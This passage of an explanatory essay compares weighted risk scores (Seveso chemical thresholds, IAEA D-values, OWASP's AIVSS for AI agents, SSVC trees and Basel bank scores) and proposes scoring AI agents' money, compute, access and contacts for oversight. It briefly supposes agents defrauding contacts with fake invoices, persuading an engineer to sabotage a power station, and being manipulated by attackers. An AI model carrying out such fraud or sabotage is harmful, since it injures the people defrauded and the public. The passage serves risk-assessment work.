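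Operators work out each sum separately for health, physical and environmental hazards, and a total of 1 in any of them is enough. A substance with more than one of these hazards counts towards the sum for each. In an example from Mallafrè Garcia and colleagues, chlorine counts towards the health and environmental sums but not the physical one.

Here is an invented site with the directive's real lower-tier thresholds.

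| Substance | Amount | Threshold | Health | Physical | Environmental |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine | 6 t | 10 t | 0.60 | – | 0.60 |
| Hydrogen chloride (liquefied) | 12 t | 25 t | 0.48 | – | – |
| Liquefied petroleum gas | 15 t | 50 t | – | 0.30 | – |
| Total | | | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The site holds less than the threshold amount of each substance, but the health sum brings it under the rules. It is a lower-tier site because the health sum with upper-tier thresholds is only 0.29. If the operator cut the chlorine to 5 tonnes, the health sum would fall to 0.98 and the rules would no longer cover the site. A single sum over all three substances would still be 1.28, which would keep the site under the rules, but the directive doesn't add explosion risk to poisoning risk.

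The thresholds act as weights. Phosgene, a highly toxic gas, has a lower-tier threshold of 0.3 tonnes, so a tonne of it counts as much as 33 tonnes of chlorine, regardless of price.

The European Commission's *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025) found that installations across Europe now operate more safely. This is weak evidence that the thresholds are well chosen, because the directive also imposes many other duties. The directive's annex lists the thresholds without deriving them, and most are round numbers such as 5, 50 and 200.

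### Deriving a threshold from a defined harm

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has published the whole derivation for radioactive materials in *Dangerous quantities of radioactive material (D-values)* (2006). A material's D-value is the amount that, if uncontrolled, could kill someone or cause a permanent injury that lowers their quality of life. To calculate it, the IAEA works out how a person might come into contact with the material, how large a dose would do that much harm, and how much material would deliver that dose.

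In one scenario, someone spends 100 hours about a metre from an unshielded source, perhaps because it is lying in a bedroom or workshop. The IAEA takes 1 gray to the torso as the harmful dose, where a gray measures the radiation energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue. The source must therefore deliver 10 milligrays an hour. Suppose one terabecquerel of a material (an amount in which a trillion atoms decay each second) delivers 100 milligrays an hour at that distance. The threshold is then 0.1 terabecquerels. In general,

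threshold = harmful dose ÷ (hourly dose from one terabecquerel × hours of exposure).

Accident records give some support for the figure of 10 milligrays. The smallest source reported to have killed people in this way delivered between 20 and 50 milligrays an hour at one metre.

In another scenario, someone carries the source in a pocket for 10 hours, and the harmful dose is 25 grays to the flesh beside it, which is enough to kill the tissue. Other scenarios cover material that has spread, which people might breathe in after a fire or explosion, swallow after handling a leaking container, drink in a public water supply or get on their skin. Each material therefore has one threshold for when it stays sealed and another for when it spreads, and the D-value is the lower of the two.

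| Material | Threshold if sealed (TBq) | Threshold if spread (TBq) | D-value (TBq) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt-60 | 0.03 | 30 | 0.03 |
| Caesium-137 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.1 |
| Polonium-210 | 8,000 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Tritium | no limit | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Polonium is nearly harmless in a sealed capsule but deadly inside the body, so its D-value comes entirely from the scenarios in which it spreads. A terabecquerel of cobalt-60 counts as much as about 67,000 terabecquerels of tritium. That ratio follows from physics, medicine and the scenarios, so no panel of experts had to guess it directly.

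The scenarios still depend on chosen assumptions. For a fire or explosion, the IAEA assumes that a tenth of the material becomes breathable and that one person inhales a thousandth of that. The thousandth fits someone who spends half an hour in a closed room. For someone 100 metres away outdoors, the IAEA considers a millionth reasonable, which would make the inhalation thresholds 1,000 times higher.

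The IAEA calculated D-values by two methods. One used experts' judgement of which doses are dangerous, and the other used a model of the dose at which 5% of exposed people would suffer the harm. The results agreed well, which supports the medical side of the calculation. The agreement is weaker evidence that the scenarios are the right ones, because both methods used much the same scenarios.

The IAEA's *Categorization of Radioactive Sources* ranks sources by dividing the activity of each by its D-value. When different materials are in the same room or store, regulators can add the ratios, as in Seveso. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also adds fractions to decide which locations need extra security, under its *Appendix A to Part 37*.

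Adding D-value ratios can overstate the danger, because each material's worst case may come from a different scenario. Suppose a storeroom holds half a D-value of caesium-137 and half a D-value of polonium-210, for a total of 1. If both stay sealed, the polonium adds almost nothing and the total for that scenario is about 0.5. If both spread in a fire, the caesium adds almost nothing and the total is again about 0.5. The total reaches 1 only if someone spends days near sealed caesium and also takes in the polonium.

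### Fractions for Agents A and B

The same method needs a threshold for each resource an AI agent holds. The thresholds below are invented.

| Resource | Threshold | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $50,000 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Computing time | 5,000 GPU-hours | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Access | 4 systems | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Contacts | 2,500 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Total | | 1.19 | 2.45 |

Both agents exceed 1, although neither reaches the threshold for any single resource. Separate caps at the same levels would have let both through.

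Under these thresholds, one GPU-hour counts as much as $10, one contact as much as $20 and one system as much as $12,500. At $10 per GPU-hour, A and B have equal combined scores for money and computing, so B's higher total comes entirely from systems and contacts. A would rank above B if the threshold for money were below about $17,900.

The meaning of the fractions depends on the harm used to set the thresholds. Suppose each threshold is the amount of a resource that would let an agent cause $100,000 of losses. For contacts, the agent might send everyone a fake invoice for $10,000, and one person in 250 might pay. With 2,500 contacts, that makes ten payments, or $100,000. If losses from the four resources add up, A could cause $119,000 of losses and B $245,000.

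An operator could also copy Seveso's separate sums. One sum, for manipulating people, might add money and contacts, and another, for attacking computer systems, might add computing and access. A would then score 0.84 and 0.35 and fall outside the rules, while B would score 0.90 and 1.55 and still be covered. But money can also pay for rented computers and stolen logins. If it counts in both sums, A's total for computer attacks rises to 1.15 and the rules cover A again. Seveso already counts chlorine in two of its three sums, and money would probably belong in every sum for agents.

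Seveso operators count the largest amount of a substance likely to be present at any one time. For an agent, this would mean counting the limit on its company card instead of what it has spent so far. Operators can also ignore a substance held at 2% of its threshold or less, if its location means it couldn't set off a major accident elsewhere on the site. If the threshold for contacts were 2,500, 50 or fewer contacts would not count toward the sum. The condition about accidents would matter a great deal here, because one of those 50 might be able to reset passwords for the whole company.

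### Which harm, and how much of it

All the thresholds in a sum have to refer to the same level of harm. If $50,000 is enough to cause a moderate loss and 4 systems are enough to bankrupt a company, 0.8 of the first threshold is hardly comparable to 0.8 of the second. Someone therefore has to pick the level. If every threshold rises by the same factor, the choice affects which agents fall under the rules but not how they rank. At a harm level of $1 million, A would score 0.119 and B 0.245, and neither would need special attention.

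Seveso's thresholds don't always rise in proportion from the lower tier to the upper, though, so the ranking of two sites can reverse between tiers. The thresholds are 5 and 50 tonnes for hydrogen, and 50 and 200 tonnes for liquefied petroleum gas. A tonne of hydrogen therefore counts as much as 10 tonnes of petroleum gas in the lower tier, but only 4 in the upper. A site with 4 tonnes of hydrogen scores 0.8 on the lower-tier sum, ahead of a site with 30 tonnes of petroleum gas, which scores 0.6. On the upper-tier sum, the hydrogen site scores 0.08 and the petroleum gas site 0.15.

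D-values also depend on which harms are counted. They cover deterministic effects, meaning injuries such as burns and radiation sickness that appear only above a certain dose, but not the risk of cancer or the cost of cleaning up. Including non-fatal harm to a foetus would have made the thresholds for sealed sources about ten times lower, but the IAEA left it out because it thought that an accident involving a woman at the most sensitive stage of pregnancy would be very rare.

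These omissions have led to a long US dispute over dirty bombs, which use explosives to scatter radioactive material. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, concluded that releases too small to cause deterministic effects may still have serious, lasting social and economic consequences. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, wants the NRC to consider such consequences when it decides which sources need more security. GAO cited experts and two 2018 studies from Sandia, a US national laboratory, which found that smaller amounts of some materials could have an impact comparable to that of much larger amounts. According to the NRC, GAO assumed that a large dirty bomb could cause up to $30 billion in damage and cleanup costs, and about 1,500 deaths from the evacuation.

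The NRC has kept its definition of harm, telling The Washington Times (2024) that prompt deaths and deterministic effects were still the main consequences it considered. Radiation measurements cannot settle the dispute, which is about whether an evacuated city centre is a harm the rules should prevent.

Basing the thresholds on a different kind of harm would probably also change the weights between materials. Iridium-192 has a D-value of 0.08 terabecquerels, so it counts slightly more per terabecquerel than caesium-137. But iridium-192 loses half its activity in about 74 days, while caesium-137 takes about 30 years. If the thresholds included the cost of long-term contamination, caesium would very likely count for more.

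Operators of AI agents would have the same problem with different kinds of loss. A threshold based on stolen money would give a large weight to payroll access and almost none to a database of medical records, while one based on breaches of privacy would do the opposite. Deriving weights from harm still requires an arbitrary choice, but operators would be choosing which harm to prevent, and how much of it, instead of how many dollars a contact is worth. Operators and the people at risk can at least have an opinion about which harms to prevent, and how much.

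For one purpose, reporting accidents, the European Union's Seveso rules don't require anyone to convert one kind of harm into another, such as deaths into damaged buildings. Governments must notify the European Commission if an accident involves at least 5% of a substance's upper-tier threshold or has any one of several listed consequences, such as a death.

### Where agents differ from chemicals

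The harm an agent can do with 2,000 contacts depends on how persuasive it is, whereas a terabecquerel of cobalt-60 delivers the same dose at one metre whoever owns it. If a new model got one contact in 50 to pay the fake invoice instead of one in 250, the threshold for contacts would fall from 2,500 to 500. Agent A's total would rise to 1.35 and agent B's to 5.65, with no change in what either agent holds.

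Radioactive materials have a milder version of this problem, because some decay into more dangerous ones. The IAEA therefore bases each D-value on the most dangerous mixture that could form within ten years. An operator could similarly set thresholds for the best model it expects to install before the next review. It would need a wide margin, because a year of progress in AI is much harder to predict than ten years of radioactive decay.

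Chemical thresholds also vary with the form of a substance. Ammonium nitrate has four entries in the Seveso annex, with lower-tier thresholds from 10 tonnes for rejected material to 5,000 tonnes for certain fertilisers. Contacts differ too, so an operator could set a lower threshold for people who can approve payments than for newsletter subscribers, but each new entry needs its own scenario.

The IAEA also adjusts for circumstances after it calculates the ratios. Some radioactive generators would fall into the second most dangerous of its five categories based on activity alone, but the IAEA puts them in the first because they tend to stand unsupervised in remote places. An agent that works for days without anyone checking its actions might likewise deserve a higher category than its total alone would give it. The IAEA acknowledges that such adjustments, and the boundaries between the categories,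 rest largely on judgement.

Adding fractions also misses the extra damage that resources can do in combination. An agent with access to one payroll system and one contact who approves payments scores 0.25 + 0.0004, or about 0.25, which corresponds to $25,000 of damage. If the two together let it redirect a payroll of $500,000, the score is too low by a factor of 20. Seveso's sum also misses combinations. Bleach and acid release chlorine gas when they mix, but storing them side by side doesn't raise the total.

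The gap is less serious for Seveso because the sum determines which sites have further duties, not how much a site may hold, and a safety report can deal with dangerous mixtures. For agents, a total above 1 could likewise signal that someone should review the agent's resources as a whole. If the total were used to limit what agents may hold, it would need a separate check for combinations like the one above.

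### When every resource looks dangerous

Worst-case weights work well when many things are harmless. Potassium-40, which occurs naturally in food, has no radiation threshold in the IAEA's table. It is hard to think of a resource for AI agents that would also need no threshold. An agent could persuade a single contact, such as an engineer, to sabotage a power station. If that scenario sets the threshold for contacts at 1, A scores 100 on contacts alone and B scores 2,000. Every agent that can send an email would fall under the rules, so the rules would no longer help an operator decide which agents to examine.

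When the IAEA faced a smaller version of this problem, it chose realistic scenarios over the worst imaginable ones because excessively low thresholds would waste resources and mislead the public about the risk. It accepts that less than a D-value can be dangerous, for instance if someone deliberately swallows the material. A "worst-case" weight is therefore based on the worst case that someone considered reasonable. Past accidents help to settle what is reasonable for radioactive sources, but AI agents have a much shorter record, and the scenarios that worry people most haven't happened.

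The best reply to these objections is that a published scenario gives critics something specific to dispute. Someone who thinks people might carry a source in a pocket for 20 hours instead of 10 can halve the threshold for that scenario and see which D-values change. Critics can't test the equal weights in the Composite Index of National Capability this way, because those weights don't rest on any claim about steel or soldiers that could be false.

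Publishing the scenario doesn't guarantee that anyone will revise it. In 2024, GAO reported that the NRC had not added socioeconomic consequences to its rules and had not carried out 11 of the 18 recommendations GAO made since 2012. But because the scenario is public, GAO and the NRC know exactly what they disagree about, and other regulators can choose differently.

Some disputes about agents would be easier to settle than that one because they are questions of fact. For example, an operator could have the agent send fake invoices to volunteers who have agreed to such tests, and measure whether one in 250 or one in 50 pays. The operator could also borrow the IAEA's 5% and set the threshold for contacts at the number with which the agent causes a $100,000 loss in 5% of simulated runs. But these tests would not measure how bad a $100,000 loss is compared with a leak of medical records.

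## OWASP's risk score for AI agents

Security teams already compare leaks, sabotage and outages on one scale when they rate software flaws. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives each flaw a severity from 0 to 10, and OWASP, a software security nonprofit, has extended it to AI agents under the name AIVSS. Version 0.8, which Huang (2026) announced in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, seems to be the latest.

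AIVSS measures the risk from a particular flaw in an agent, not the agent's power. It is still a useful comparison because its formula combines an agent's access, autonomy and other features into one number, as a power score would have to.

### From ten ratings to one score

The calculation starts from the flaw's CVSS base score. This score depends on how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw and how much harm that would do to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the flawed system and others connected to it (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025, *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*).

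The scorer then rates ten features of the agent as 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (full). The last two columns of the table show ratings for two invented agents. One pays a company's staff without asking for approval, and the other looks things up and answers questions but can't change any outside system.

| Factor | What earns a 1 | Payroll agent | Research assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in critical systems without human approval | 1 | 0 |
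| Tools | Broad tools with high authority | 1 | 0 |
| Language | Plain-language prompts directly drive its actions | 1 | 0.5 |
| Context | Broad signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 0 | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Behaviour varies widely, with weak safeguards | 0.5 | 1 |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it took an action | 0 | 1 |
| Persistence | Long-term memory lasts across sessions | 0.5 | 1 |
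| Identity | Can switch roles or cross between customers' accounts | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Complex coordination with other agents | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | Can alter its tools or control flow, or run code it writes | 0 | 0.5 |
| Factor sum | | 5 | 5 |

The ten ratings have equal weight. Their sum goes into two formulas:

uplift = (10 − base) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

score = (base + uplift) × mitigation factor

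The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or missing safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

Suppose both agents have a flaw with a base of 6.0 and a threat multiplier of 0.97. The uplift is 4 × 0.5 × 0.97 = 1.94, so each agent scores 7.9, in the High band (7.0 to 8.9). With a factor sum of 8, the score would be 9.1, which is Critical. Strong mitigation would lower that score to 6.1, which is Medium.

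Because the uplift fills part of the gap between the base and 10, an agent's features raise the score more when the flaw is mild. Raising Tools from 0 to 1 adds 0.77 points at a base of 2.1 but only 0.06 at a base of 9.4. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually steers an online assistant into giving inaccurate answers. The flaw has a base of 2.1, but the assistant's factor sum of 6.5 lifts the score to 7.1. In such cases, OWASP recommends restricting the agent instead of concentrating on the flaw. An operator has to go back to the ten separate ratings to decide what to restrict.

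If the base were zero, which in CVSS means no vulnerability, the formula would still give this assistant 6.3. The score would then be 0.97 times the factor sum, the closest AIVSS comes to a power score. Tools and Identity describe access, and Multi-agent covers contacts with other agents. But no factor counts money, computing time or human contacts, which a power score should cover, so Agent B's 4,000 GPU-hours and 2,000 contacts would add nothing by themselves.

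### Why unlike agents get the same score

The payroll agent could redirect everyone's salary, but it has the same factor sum as an assistant that can't pay anyone. The formula gives every factor equal weight, so the assistant's long memory and unpredictable behaviour offset its lack of tools. Of the 59,049 possible sets of ratings, 8,953 add up to exactly 5.

OWASP describes agents' capabilities as force multipliers, but its formula adds them. Like any weighted sum, it therefore misses complements, which are capabilities that increase each other's effect. For example, full autonomy adds the same amount to the score whether an agent has broad tools or none.

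The agents in two of OWASP's ten worked examples have the same factor sum, 7.5, even though the harms differ. In one example, malware tricks a water-treatment agent into shutting off a city's supply. In the other, a disgruntled employee gets a public-relations agent to leak company data.

The AIVSS base score is supposed to distinguish such cases, because OWASP asks scorers to include the damage to every system a compromised agent could reach through its tools. But access then counts twice, once in the base score and once under Tools. Scorers may also apply the instruction inconsistently. For the water agent, OWASP rates the effect on other systems as none but gives a full point for Multi-agent because the agent coordinates with downstream infrastructure. The final scores are 9.2 for the water agent and 8.9 for the public-relations agent.

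The uplift also pushes the scores together. The ten examples have base scores from 2.1 to 9.4, with three Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. After the uplift, the scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven Critical and three High. Only one pair changes places, although OWASP warns that the uplift can greatly change the order of findings. An operator with time to fix three of the ten would find the original CVSS bands more useful. All the examples assume weak or no mitigation, so the scores of a real set of agents might be more spread out.

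### Adding up ordinal ratings

OWASP warns that AIVSS scores are not interval data, so a step from 5.0 to 6.0 need not represent the same increase in harm as a step from 9.0 to 10.0. It therefore tells users not to average scores across findings. It also tells them to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equal because both are Critical, but 6.8 and 7.2 as different because they fall in different bands. By the same rule, 7.2 and 8.8 are equal. The band boundaries come from CVSS, not from data on AI agents.

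The formula is hard to reconcile with this warning. The ten ratings are ordinal, like levels of permission, and OWASP's own reporting format calls them ordinal. Yet the formula averages them by dividing the factor sum by 10, even though users are told not to average the scores.

The choice of 0.5 for "partial" can decide which agent ranks higher. An agent with four full factors has a sum of 4.0, and one with nine partial factors has 4.5. If "partial" counted as 0.4, the second agent's sum would be 3.6 and the order would reverse. The rating instructions give no reason to think 0.5 is more accurate than 0.4.

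The same difficulty affects the rest of the calculation. Subtracting the base from 10 makes sense only if distances on the CVSS scale are meaningful, and multiplying by 0.67 requires a true zero. CVSS itself turns qualitative choices into numbers. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) explains that in version 3.1, scorers choose an option from a list for each factor, and each option has a fixed coefficient.

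Treating the sum as a convention for sorting findings, not a measurement, would remove the inconsistency. The formula would then be a policy of counting two partial capabilities as much as one full capability. That policy would still need a reason or a test against real incidents, and OWASP gives neither for the equal weights. It does say that a survey of its contributors supports a "weighted, multi-factor scoring approach", but all ten weights in the formula are the same.

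OWASP calls only one constant provisional, the 0.67 multiplier for strong mitigation. The score's designers agreed on this value and plan to adjust it as organisations report how well their safeguards work. It reduces even a score of 10 to 6.7, so a flaw in an agent with strong safeguards can never be rated above Medium. With a multiplier of 0.70, a score of 10 would fall to 7.0, which is still High.

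The change of formula moved the same flaw, in the same agent, from Medium to Critical. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for AI agents, used version 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum. A flaw with a base of 8.9 and, judging by the result, a factor sum of 4 scored (8.9 + 4) ÷ 2 × 0.97 = 6.3. Version 0.8 gives 9.3 for the same inputs. The new formula is more sensible in one way, since averaging could make a serious flaw look mild just because the agent had few of the ten features.

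### A decision tree in place of a score

Some security researchers object to CVSS itself. In *Time to Change the CVSS?* (2021), Spring, Hatleback and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute argued that organisations misuse it to set priorities and assess risk, although its designers meant it to measure technical severity. They also argued that its formula has no formal or empirical justification. One of them, Art Manion, had contributed to CVSS and had already criticised it in a 2017 talk, *Desperately Seeking Severity*.

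The institute's alternative is Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree that ends in an action instead of a number. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has its own version with four questions:

- Have attackers exploited the flaw, or has anyone published a way to do so?
- Can attackers automate the attack?
- Would they gain partial or total control of the software?
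- Would the effect on the organisation's mission and on public well-being be low, medium or high?

The answers lead to one of four actions. Track means fixing the flaw on the usual schedule, and Track* means doing the same but watching it more closely. Attend means fixing it sooner and involving supervisors. Act means fixing it as soon as possible and involving the organisation's leaders.

Koscinski and colleagues had a security team apply this tree to 600 flaws in Microsoft products, 13 of which attackers had already exploited. If the effect on mission and well-being was high, all 13 were rated Act. If it was medium, eight were Act and five were Attend. If it was low, eight were Attend and five were Track. The right action therefore depends on who uses the software, as the designers of SSVC intended.

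A short invented tree can separate the two agents that AIVSS scores equally:

1. Can the agent change payroll or another critical system? If not, review it once a year. If so, go to question 2.
2. Does a person approve each change? If so, review the agent every month. If not, go to question 3.
3. Can the operator easily undo a change? If so, set a daily limit. If not, require approval from now on.

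The research assistant stops at the first question. The payroll agent reaches the third, and because salaries sent to the wrong account may be hard to recover, its operator has to start approving payments. The tree reaches these results without anyone having to decide how much opacity is equivalent to payroll access. It also accounts for how factors interact, since autonomy matters only if the agent can change something important.

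Someone still has to choose an action for every path. CISA's questions produce 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 paths, few enough for a committee to check one by one. A full tree for the ten AIVSS factors would have 59,049 paths. To reduce that number, CERT/CC, a security team at the Software Engineering Institute, groups information into an "agentic impact level" in a decision table for AIVSS, and recommends working out that level from a few smaller tables. Grouping can hide differences between agents, as adding factor scores can, but a critic can look up the exact row of a table that treats two agents alike.

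A tree also can't replace a number in a penalty or a shared budget, and it can't rank cases that lead to the same action. In the Microsoft sample, when mission impact was high, ties left 279 flaws in the "top 20" under CISA's tree. CVSS did only somewhat better, with 198.

### Using both, and whether scorers agree

OWASP is developing an SSVC method for AI agents alongside AIVSS. It regards the two as complementary because an SSVC decision tree can turn an AIVSS severity band into a decision that suits a particular organisation. The AIVSS score is also useful by itself, for example for entering agents' flaws in a company's risk register next to its other risks.

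How well this works depends on the questions in the tree. If the first question is about the AIVSS band, the payroll agent and the research assistant both enter as High, and the tree loses the difference between them. If the tree instead has separate questions about autonomy and access, it doesn't need the summed score.

An organisation that uses both CVSS and SSVC may also get conflicting advice. Koscinski and colleagues found that the two systems agreed about as often as chance would predict. This may be partly because of how the researchers divided the scores into categories for comparison. They also point out that CVSS rates how severe a flaw is, while SSVC recommends what to do next.

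OWASP reports no test of whether different people would give the same agent the same AIVSS score. Small disagreements could matter, because raising one of the public-relations agent's ratings by half a point would move it from High to Critical. In a survey of 196 CVSS users, participants rated several metrics inconsistently for common types of flaw. Of the 59 who took part in a follow-up, 68% gave the same flaws different severity ratings than they had the first time. The Microsoft study can't show whether people apply SSVC more consistently, because only one team used the tree.

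In December 2025, OWASP asked its contributors to rank the ten kinds of risk by severity. The averages differed by at most 31% of the possible range, which OWASP takes as a sign that the risks are closely linked. But averages can also be close when contributors disagree. If half of them rank a risk first and half rank it last, its average is in the middle.

Contributors ranked manipulation of an agent's goals among the three most serious risks, but its worked example has the lowest AIVSS score of the ten. This is only weak evidence against the formula, because the example describes a mild case in which the assistant just gives inaccurate answers.

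## Bank rules: what happens when the scored party responds to the score

Unlike software flaws scored with AIVSS, large banks react to their scores, because those with higher scores must hold more capital. This capital is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. The score comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets standards for bank regulators around the world. Researchers have spent years studying how banks respond to the score.

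### Thirteen shares and one surcharge

The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* sets out a score for how much damage a bank's failure would do to the world economy, not how likely the bank is to fail. The score uses 13 indicators in five categories, and each category counts for 20%.

| Category | Indicators and weights |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures (20%) |
| Cross-border activity | Claims (10%), liabilities (10%) |
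| Interconnectedness | Lending to other financial firms, borrowing from them, securities issued (6.67% each) |
| Substitutability | Assets held in custody (6.67%), payments (6.67%), underwriting (3.33%), trading volume (3.33%) |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, hard-to-value assets, securities held for trading or sale (6.67% each) |

For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for a sample made up mainly of the world's 75 largest banks, then multiplies by 10,000. A bank with 3% of the total gets 300 points. The overall score is the average of the five category scores, so it weights world shares equally, as the national capability index does.

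A hypothetical bank with 180 points for size, 330 for cross-border activity, 220 for interconnectedness, 120 for substitutability and 350 for complexity has a score of 240, the average of the five. Banks that score 130 or more are listed as globally important and sorted into buckets 100 points wide, which determine how much extra capital they need. The requirement is 1% of risk-weighted assets (a total in which riskier assets count for more) from 130 to 229 points, 1.5% from 230 to 329, 2% from 330 to 429 and 2.5% from 430 to 529. Each further bucket adds a full percentage point. If the hypothetical bank has €800 billion of risk-weighted assets, it needs €12 billion of extra capital at 240 points but only €8 billion at 229.

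Banks regularly move between buckets. In November 2026, Walker (2026) reported in *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief* that BNP Paribas's surcharge would rise to 2% and MUFG's would fall to 1%.

In 2013 the Committee found that the substitutability category was affecting banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody (holding securities for clients) more than it had intended. It therefore capped the category at 500 points, which adds at most 100 to the overall score. A custody bank with 900 points in that category and 80 in each of the other four would score 244 without the cap and 164 with it. The cap would lower its capital requirement by half a percentage point.

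By adding the cap, the Committee in effect admitted that equal weights had produced a tradeoff it didn't want. As a side effect, a bank already above 500 can take on more custody business without gaining any points for substitutability. The Committee regards the cap as provisional and has said it will look for a better method so that it can remove the cap.

### Lower scores at the end of the year

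Most of the indicators are snapshots from the last day of a bank's financial year. A bank can therefore lower its score by shrinking for a few weeks and growing back in January, a practice known as window dressing.

A bank can easily lower its score by cutting its repos. In a repo, a bank sells a security and agrees to buy it back soon afterwards, often within days, so it can shrink its repo business by not renewing some deals. Many repos are with foreign financial firms, so the cut can lower three category scores at once. If the invented bank lowers its size score by 10 points, its cross-border activity score by 20 and its interconnectedness score by 25, its overall score falls from 240 to 229, and it needs €4 billion less capital for the following period.

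In a study for the European Central Bank, *Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour?*, Behn, Mangiante and colleagues (2018) examined whether 97 euro area banks lowered their scores at year-end. They estimated each bank's score every quarter from mid-2014 to the end of 2017, then compared the last quarter of each year with the others, allowing for lasting differences between banks and for changes over time. Scores fell at year-end by about 2.3 points at banks with no duty to report their indicators, 5.5 at banks that had to report but were not on the G-SIB list, and 13.9 at the eight banks on the list.

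The drop was larger at reporting banks whose previous year's score was within 20 or 30 points of a bucket boundary, where a small cut is most likely to affect which bucket the bank falls in. Banks with the most repo business also cut their scores by about 7.3 points more than other banks.

Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) paper *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, used a larger sample of 166 EU banks and data up to early 2020. They found that scores fell at year-end by about 5 points at all banks, by 4 more at reporting banks and by another 12 at the 13 banks that had been on the list in at least one year. Those 13 banks' scores therefore fell by roughly 20 points in total, about 7% of their average score, though some cut theirs by more than 70 points.

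Garcia and colleagues also found that, without the year-end drop, up to 13 banks would have faced higher requirements at least once. Three would have joined the list and ten would have been in a higher bucket. The relief came to more than €31 billion of capital a year. Six banks dropped into a lower bucket at every year-end from 2015 to 2019 and were back above the boundary in the next quarter.

The count of 13 depends on assumptions, because nobody publishes scores for the other three quarters. When Garcia and colleagues estimated the year-end scores the same way as the rest, instead of using the reported ones, the count fell to nine. It fell to five when they also assumed that the world totals shrink by 15% at year-end. But banks also shrink at the end of other quarters, so comparing one quarter-end with another probably misses part of the effect.

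The score seems to be only part of the reason banks shrink in December. They have other reasons, such as taxes and contributions to deposit insurance, and some of their customers shrink too. Behn and colleagues also point out that window dressing is much older than the score. But two findings by Garcia and colleagues are hard to explain without the score. Listed banks with less capital to spare cut their scores by more. And listed banks shrank no more than other reporting banks if they also had a national surcharge at least as high as the global one, in which case a lower global score gains them nothing. FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’* reports that, in the Committee's own research, window dressing by listed banks accounted for about half of the observed year-end contraction, which seems a fair summary of the mixed evidence.

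Because each bank's score depends on its share of the totals, one bank's window dressing also affects the others' scores. Naylor (2024) warns that a few banks can change the capital requirements of all of them this way. Suppose a bank has 2.2% of every total and scores 220. If every other bank shrinks by 5% at year-end, the first bank's share rises to 2.31% and its score to 231. It moves up a bucket even though its own size hasn't changed, so it has a reason to window dress too.

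Behn and colleagues also found that listed banks' scores had been falling gradually from year to year, which is what the Committee wanted, so the response was not all evasion. The December dip is a problem because the bank is just as large in January, while its clients may have had trouble finding repos or derivatives in the meantime.

### Averaging over the year

The obvious remedy is to score an average instead of a single day. Torstensson and Welz (2023), in *Policy options to address window dressing in the G-SIB framework*, attribute mismeasured risk to reporting at a single point in time. When the Committee proposed a change in 2024, it asked for views on averages of quarter-end, month-end or daily figures and preferred daily ones, according to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*.

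The choice matters a good deal, for example if a bank scores 225 in the last two weeks of December and 250 the rest of the year.

| Figures used | Score | Surcharge |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end only | 225 | 1% |
| Average of quarter-ends | 244 | 1.5% |
| Average of month-ends | 248 | 1.5% |
| Daily average | 249 | 1.5% |

With quarter-end averages, the bank could still reach the lower bucket with one dip, but it would have to cut its score by about a third instead of by less than a tenth. It could also make a smaller dip four times a year. With daily averages, a two-week dip would not be enough, even if the bank shut down completely. The bank would have to stay smaller for most of the year, which would make it less important in reality.

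Some older evidence suggests that averaging works. Garcia and colleagues cite a 1992 study by Allen and Saunders, which found that US banks window dressed their capital ratios in the late 1970s and the 1980s, and that much of this disappeared when regulators relied more on quarterly averages.

The Committee has taken a long time to get this far. In March 2026, its oversight body endorsed a review of the method's governance and transparency (BIS, *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III*, 2026). On 16 October, the Committee published its final amendments on window dressing and a consultation on the whole method (Basel Committee, 2026). The new surcharges for BNP Paribas and MUFG followed about six weeks later. They are almost certainly still based on year-end figures, because the Committee scores banks on data from the previous financial year.

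Averaging leaves the jumps between buckets in place. A bank that averages 231 can cut its capital surcharge by half a percentage point by losing two points, while a bank that averages 300 gets no reduction for losing 60. A surcharge that rose a little with every point would give both banks the same reason to shrink, and neither would gain much from a last-minute cut of a few points.

### A wrong risk weight and a second limit

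The risk-weighted assets behind these surcharges are themselves a weighted sum. A risky loan might have a weight of 100% and a safe bond a much lower one, and the basic capital requirement is a percentage of that sum. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Committee added a leverage ratio, which Behn and colleagues call a backstop. It requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, with every asset counted in full however safe it looks.

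A hypothetical bank shows why a backstop might help. It has €10 billion of capital and can buy loans, which earn 1.5% a year after costs, or securities, which earn 0.5%. The rules require capital equal to 10% of risk-weighted assets. Loans have a risk weight of 100%. Securities should have a weight of 50%, but the regulator has mistakenly set it at 25%.

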